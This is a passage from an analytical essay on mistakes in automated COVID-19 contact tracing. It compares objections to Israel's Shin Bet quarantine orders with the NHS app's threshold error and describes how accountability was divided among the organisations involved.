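That official example is very easy, because a person who has met nobody cannot have had a real contact. The cashier's case is much harder. She served customers from behind a screen all week and had lunch with a friend, and her alert gives no date. The operator should probably release her if the contact was at the till, but she should stay at home if it was at lunch. Neither she nor the operator can tell which it was, so a cautious operator would presumably tell her to isolate.

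There appears to be no public record of how many people rang either service to dispute an alert, or what staff told them.

### Israel's quarantine orders

In March 2020, Israel began using its domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, to trace contacts. When somebody tested positive, the Health Ministry sent the agency their name, identity number and phone number. The agency searched up to two weeks of phone data for people who had been within about two metres of them for at least 15 minutes. The ministry then sent those people a text message with a binding order to isolate. Nobody had installed anything or agreed to take part. The ministry also gave the police a list of people who had to isolate.

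From July 2020 a temporary Israeli law governed objections. *כתב תשובה מטעם המשיבים 2-5 לעתירה* (2020), the State Attorney's Office's reply to a petition against the law, describes the procedure. The ministry had to take account of the person's own declaration about where they had been at the time. It could ask the Shin Bet to check the patient's data again, and if it refused the objection it had to give reasons within 24 hours. The Shin Bet also gave the ministry the date, time and place of the last close contact, so an Israeli reviewer could know what a helpline worker in Belfast could not, including who the patient was.

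*Tracking Citizens* (2021), an article by the law scholar Tamar Hostovsky Brandes on Verfassungsblog, reports that people who disputed an alert had to stay in isolation while they waited. They therefore needed to get through quickly, and at first many could not. The Health Ministry's first weekly report to parliament under the law, *דיווח לפי חוק הסמכת שירות הביטחון הכללי לסייע במאמץ הלאומי לצמצום התפשטות* (Agmon, 2020), describes overloaded hotlines, long waits and dropped calls. The ministry had sent about 77,000 messages to patients and contacts in a week. It brought in staff from the army's Home Front Command and, because people were struggling to object, waited three days before adding anyone to the list for the police.

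The ministry also found some mistakes without waiting for complaints. It cancelled about 2,400 orders after the Shin Bet sent corrected files. It cancelled another 44 because a patient had apparently given the phone number of the manager of the institution where he was staying, so the agency had traced the manager's contacts instead of the patient's.

Some recipients went to court. Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020) describes a man who had supposedly spent the night in the same room as a patient but said he was asleep at home. Another plaintiff lived in London.

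### Two in five objected

Israel's Health Ministry told 528,966 people to isolate between 1 July and 2 September 2020, and 203,838 of them (38.5%) objected. These totals come from the Knesset's *ניתוח נתוני משרד הבריאות*, in which lawyers for its Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee combined the ministry's weekly figures.

| What happened to the objection | People | Share of objections |
|---|---|---|
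| Ministry released the person | 128,336 | 63.0% |
| Ministry refused | 24,506 | 12.0% |
| Ministry shortened the isolation | 524 | 0.3% |
| Still under review | 20,881 | 10.2% |
| Isolation ended before an answer | 29,591 | 14.5% |

Reviewers released more than five people for each one they refused, and about a quarter of all the people who got an order had it cancelled. This is strong evidence that later review can matter, and that people will use it when an order binds them and they know roughly what to dispute.

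The bottom row is less encouraging because more people finished their isolation while waiting for an answer than were refused, despite the 24-hour rule. The exact number is uncertain. The lawyers seem to have calculated it by subtracting the row above, which adds up pending cases from nine weekly reports and may count some people twice. If it does, the true number who got no answer in time was even higher.

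A successful objection does not prove that the order was wrong. Reviewers relied partly on what people told them, and somebody facing two weeks at home without pay has a reason to misremember. Even if half of those released had been close to a patient, about 64,000 orders, or 12% of the total, would still have been mistaken. Huq worried that human review releases the wrong people along with the right ones. The Knesset's analysis does not report how many released people later tested positive, which would test this directly. The ministry knew who had been released, so in principle it could have worked this out, which no British health authority could have done.

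The releases also don't count everyone with a mistaken order, since some people must have stayed at home without objecting. Verfassungsblog gives a higher error rate, about 40% of messages, and attributes the errors to the limits of the technology, which, for example, marked people on different floors of the same building as close contacts. The two figures probably cover different periods or count different things. All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* (2021) quotes Supreme Court judge Isaac Amit as saying that "almost 400,000 people" had been wrongly quarantined. That is plausible as a count of successful objections, since at the summer's rate of about 2,000 releases a day, the total would have reached 400,000 after about 200 days, in mid-January 2021.

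If British users had disputed alerts at the Israeli rate, the NHS app would have needed about 230 full-time staff to handle disputes in its first year, compared with about 30 if one recipient in twenty had objected. They would probably have objected less often than Israelis, because they could ignore an alert.

### What the auditor and the judges did

Orders became better targeted over the summer. In the first week of July the ministry ordered 11 people to isolate for every patient whose details it sent to the Shin Bet, and by the end of August the number was about five. From mid-July onwards, between 5.7% and 6.5% of the people whom only the Shin Bet had identified later tested positive, which is close to the figure for the NHS app in late 2020. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from objections. In an official audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with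 Epidemiological Studies*, Israel's State Comptroller recommended that the Shin Bet do everything possible to learn from appeals and find out whether faults in its tools had caused them, and that the ministry reconsider the wording of the text message so that it reflected the location findings more precisely.

The audit compared phone tracking with interviews and found interviews far more accurate. About 3.5% of the contacts located by the agency turned out to be infected, against about 24% of those named in interviews. The State Attorney's Office reports that patients named about nine contacts each, about half of whom lived with them. This tilts the comparison towards interviews, because people who share a home with a patient are much more likely to catch the virus. The agency's figure rose to 7.3% when the ministry left out family members and duplicates. The gap is still too wide to attribute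 confidently to household contacts alone.

The Supreme Court first considered who could authorise the tracking. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (April 2020), it accepted the government's emergency decision for the first weeks but not indefinitely. Chachko (2020) explains in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance* that the programme could continue only if a statute explicitly authorised it. The Knesset passed one that summer. It required the government to renew its authorisation at least every 21 days and to report the number of objections every week, which is why the figures above exist.

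The Court went further on 1 March 2021. It left the law standing but ruled that the government had used it too broadly. The vote was six to one, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's mission in Geneva. From 14 March the agency could trace only the contacts of patients who refused to cooperate with an interview or did not report any contacts, according to The Times of Israel's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance to those who won't cooperate* (2021). The ruling came close to what supporters of prior review want, because patients would now be interviewed before the technology was used.

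The government had argued against this in its reply to the petition. It said that it already had about 3,000 interviewers, who could complete about 2,500 investigations a day, while the country was finding more than 2,600 new cases a day and the number was rising. At busy times an interview started about seven hours after the diagnosis, and staff needed another four to twelve hours to reach 70% of the contacts. These were serious arguments about speed, but deputy health minister Yoav Kisch's claim that the tracking had saved more than 500,000 lives was much weaker. If all nine million Israelis had caught the virus and died at the rate recorded among known patients in December 2020 (0.82%), about 74,000 would have died.

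The government revived the tracking when the Omicron variant appeared late in 2021. The Court rejected a petition against it because the authorisation was narrow and little was known about the variant. Israel Hayom's *Controversial omicron phone tracking halted following public outcry* (2021) reports that the government stopped it anyway.

Hostovsky Brandes is sceptical about the law's safeguards. She argues that the government renewed its authorisation almost automatically, and that having the Shin Bet's tool weakened the incentive to develop alternatives. But the law also gave people a right to object and required officials to publish how many did. The public learned far more about the mistakes of Israel's system than about those of the British apps, which were much less intrusive.

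Objections also exposed suspected abuse by a person, which an audit of the technology would not have found. According to All Israel News, police arrested a Health Ministry contractor on suspicion of sending his former partner into quarantine four times with false messages. Her repeated appeals had made officials suspicious.

### How the NHS set its threshold

All these cases began when someone received a message they thought was wrong. People the app should have warned but didn't have no message to dispute, so these errors come to light only if whoever runs the system looks for them. In Britain, much depended on how the threshold was set.

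According to NHS Test and Trace, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology acted out real-life situations and recorded both the Bluetooth signal and the true distance between phones. A team at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, then used these measurements to build a statistical model and generate 100,000 simulated encounters. Because the team knew the facts of each encounter, it could see which ones the app would classify correctly at any given threshold.

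Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 encounters are high-risk. At one threshold, the app might catch 6,000 of them and wrongly flag 8,000 other encounters. At a lower threshold, it might catch 8,000 and wrongly flag 15,000. The simulation provides those counts, but it can't be used to determine whether 2,000 more correct alerts are worth 7,000 more mistaken ones. The team found that six other countries, including Germany, Italy and Ireland, had balanced the two in different ways.

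Nobody in the simulation caught the virus, so an alert counted as correct if it matched what the health service considered a risky encounter. Only the later study of 7 million contacts could compare the scores with real infections.

### The change that did not happen

The app launched across England and Wales on 24 September 2020 with a new element in its score, the infectiousness of the index case. This lowered scores, so the threshold needed to fall from 900 to 180, in the units the app used at the time, but it stayed at 900. Five weeks later, the team running the app disclosed in a post on the government's health technology blog (2020) that "this change did not take place at that time".

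An encounter therefore needed five times the intended score to set off an alert. The score rises in proportion to time, so a contact that should have set off an alert after six minutes had to last half an hour at the same distance. HuffPost UK reported that thousands of people missed a warning as a result (*NHS Covid app failed to contact thousands due to software error*).

The release of 29 October corrected the mistake and also introduced a better way of estimating distance, for which the team lowered the threshold further, to 120. Kendall and colleagues found that the app then sent 2.9 times as many alerts per index case as it had in its first five weeks. The correction accounts for only part of this increase, because the new method and the move below 180 also contributed. Cases were rising fast that autumn, and more than 19 million people had downloaded the app by the end of October.

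During these weeks, some of the people the app failed to warn had received a default message about a possible exposure, which then disappeared. Wolfgang Emmerich, head of the British arm of Zühlke, the company that helped develop the app, had described these messages as signs of a near miss. Medical Device Network pointed out that many may have been genuine contacts, which the app had discarded because its threshold was wrong. Even after 13 October, when the app began telling people to ignore the messages, a user who suspected that one meant something and rang NHS 111 to ask would have had the stronger case, though neither the caller nor the operator could have known it.

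Publishing the formula would not have revealed the error either, because the formula was right. Somebody had to compare the value running on people's phones with the value the team had chosen. The app's later stages had a better safeguard, in which phones sent data to the health service on all encounters above the threshold and a sample of those below it, so staff could also examine encounters the app did not report.

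### Stopping every alert at once

The NHS app also had a "circuit breaker", a control on the central server that could stop the app from sending alerts. NHS Test and Trace lists it among its safeguards for automated decisions. It tripped automatically under conditions that officials had set in advance, for example if there were doubts about the accuracy of test results, or if the app was about to tell a large number of people to isolate.

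Pausing alerts relies on human judgement about the system instead of about Sam, and it suits an anonymous app well because nobody needs to know who receives them. If a laboratory reported thousands of false positive results in one afternoon, officials could stop the resulting alerts far more quickly than reviewers could undo them one at a time. But a pause also stops correct alerts. If 6% of recipients had the virus, holding back 10,000 alerts for a day would leave about 600 infected people without a warning.

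The health service did not use the circuit breaker when the app launched, and planned to review the criteria first. The assessment of October 2021, a year after the launch, still described this in the future tense, so it is unclear whether anybody ever turned the circuit breaker on. It would not have caught the wrong threshold, because its conditions were designed to detect too many alerts or unreliable ones, and for five weeks the app sent too few. An alarm for too few alerts would also have been useful, such as one triggered when alerts per index case fell well below what the simulations predicted.

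Israel had similar failures. In February 2021, about 65,000 unvaccinated people who should have quarantined never received the order because of a technical fault, according to The Times of Israel. The month before, the ministry did not notify some 144,000 infected people that the Shin Bet had tracked them, although the law required it to.

A change in August 2021 also cut the number of people the NHS app alerted, but this one was deliberate. After the surge in alerts that July, the government shortened the period the app searched when somebody tested positive without symptoms, from five days before the test to two. A user who had sat beside such a person four days before the test would have received an alert in July but not in August, even though the threshold stayed at 1.11. Whether or not people agreed with this change, ministers had announced it and could be asked to defend it, whereas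 nobody had decided to leave the threshold at 900.

### Who answered for the mistakes

The app's work was spread over a large number of organisations.

| Task | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Legal power to run the app | Secretary of State for Health and Social Care |
| Lawful use of personal data | Department of Health and Social Care |
| Running the app | NHS Test and Trace, later the UK Health Security Agency |
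| Modelling the threshold | Alan Turing Institute |
| Software development and monitoring | Zühlke and other contractors |
| Measuring and matching contacts | Google and Apple |
| Questions about an alert | NHS 111 and 119 |
| Supervision of data protection | Information Commissioner's Office |

The department was formally accountable for the whole system, but the explanation of the threshold error came from the people who ran the app. It appeared in a post mainly about improved technology, under a heading about keeping more people safe. The post does not explain why the change was not made or who should have made it. Responsibility was also divided over the default messages from Google and Apple. The health service had to reassure the people who received them, and could not get rid of them until there was an upgrade to the companies' software.

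The regulator did not fill this gap. *Protecting privacy during a pandemic* (Hulme, 2023), an article by an ICO director published as the app closed, describes how the ICO advised the department from the app's design to the deletion of its data. That work was valuable, but a threshold five times too high does not breach anyone's privacy. Checking whether the app warned the right people was a job for an independent auditor, and no auditor had that task.

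Northern Ireland had a simpler arrangement, in which the Department of Health led the project and its own digital team procured the app, according to the department's *DPIA for StopCOVID NI Proximity App* (2020). In Israel, the ministry was responsible for each order, but the Shin Bet located the contacts using a procedure that the law kept secret, so people could dispute the result but not the method.

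Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, has described how, in such arrangements, a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and those who built it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

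Helpline operators are the people most obviously exposed to blame when advice about an alert proves wrong. Suppose an operator tells a caller that he need not isolate, and he then infects his mother. The operator gave the advice, but the health service had given her no record of the encounter and no say in the threshold for alerts. Green gives a similar warning about front-line staff. There is little sign that the public in Britain blamed helpline workers, perhaps because so few people knew what the workers had been asked to do.

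The idea fits the users better. The privacy notice told them that they were responsible for the accuracy of what they entered, such as their vaccination status, and that a mistake could put others at risk. The cashier had to remember to pause the app whenever she sat behind her protective screen, and the Scottish Government stressed that the choice to isolate was the user's own. Each of these is reasonable on its own, but together they make it easy to blame a false alert on the cashier for forgetting to press pause, even though the designers knew that the phone could not detect a screen.

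The UK Covid-19 Inquiry held public hearings on testing, tracing and isolation in May 2025. Its published exhibits include the Northern Ireland assessment, the NHS app's final privacy notice and Hulme's article. These are evidence submitted to the Inquiry, not its findings. They record who held which role, but not why the threshold stayed at 900.
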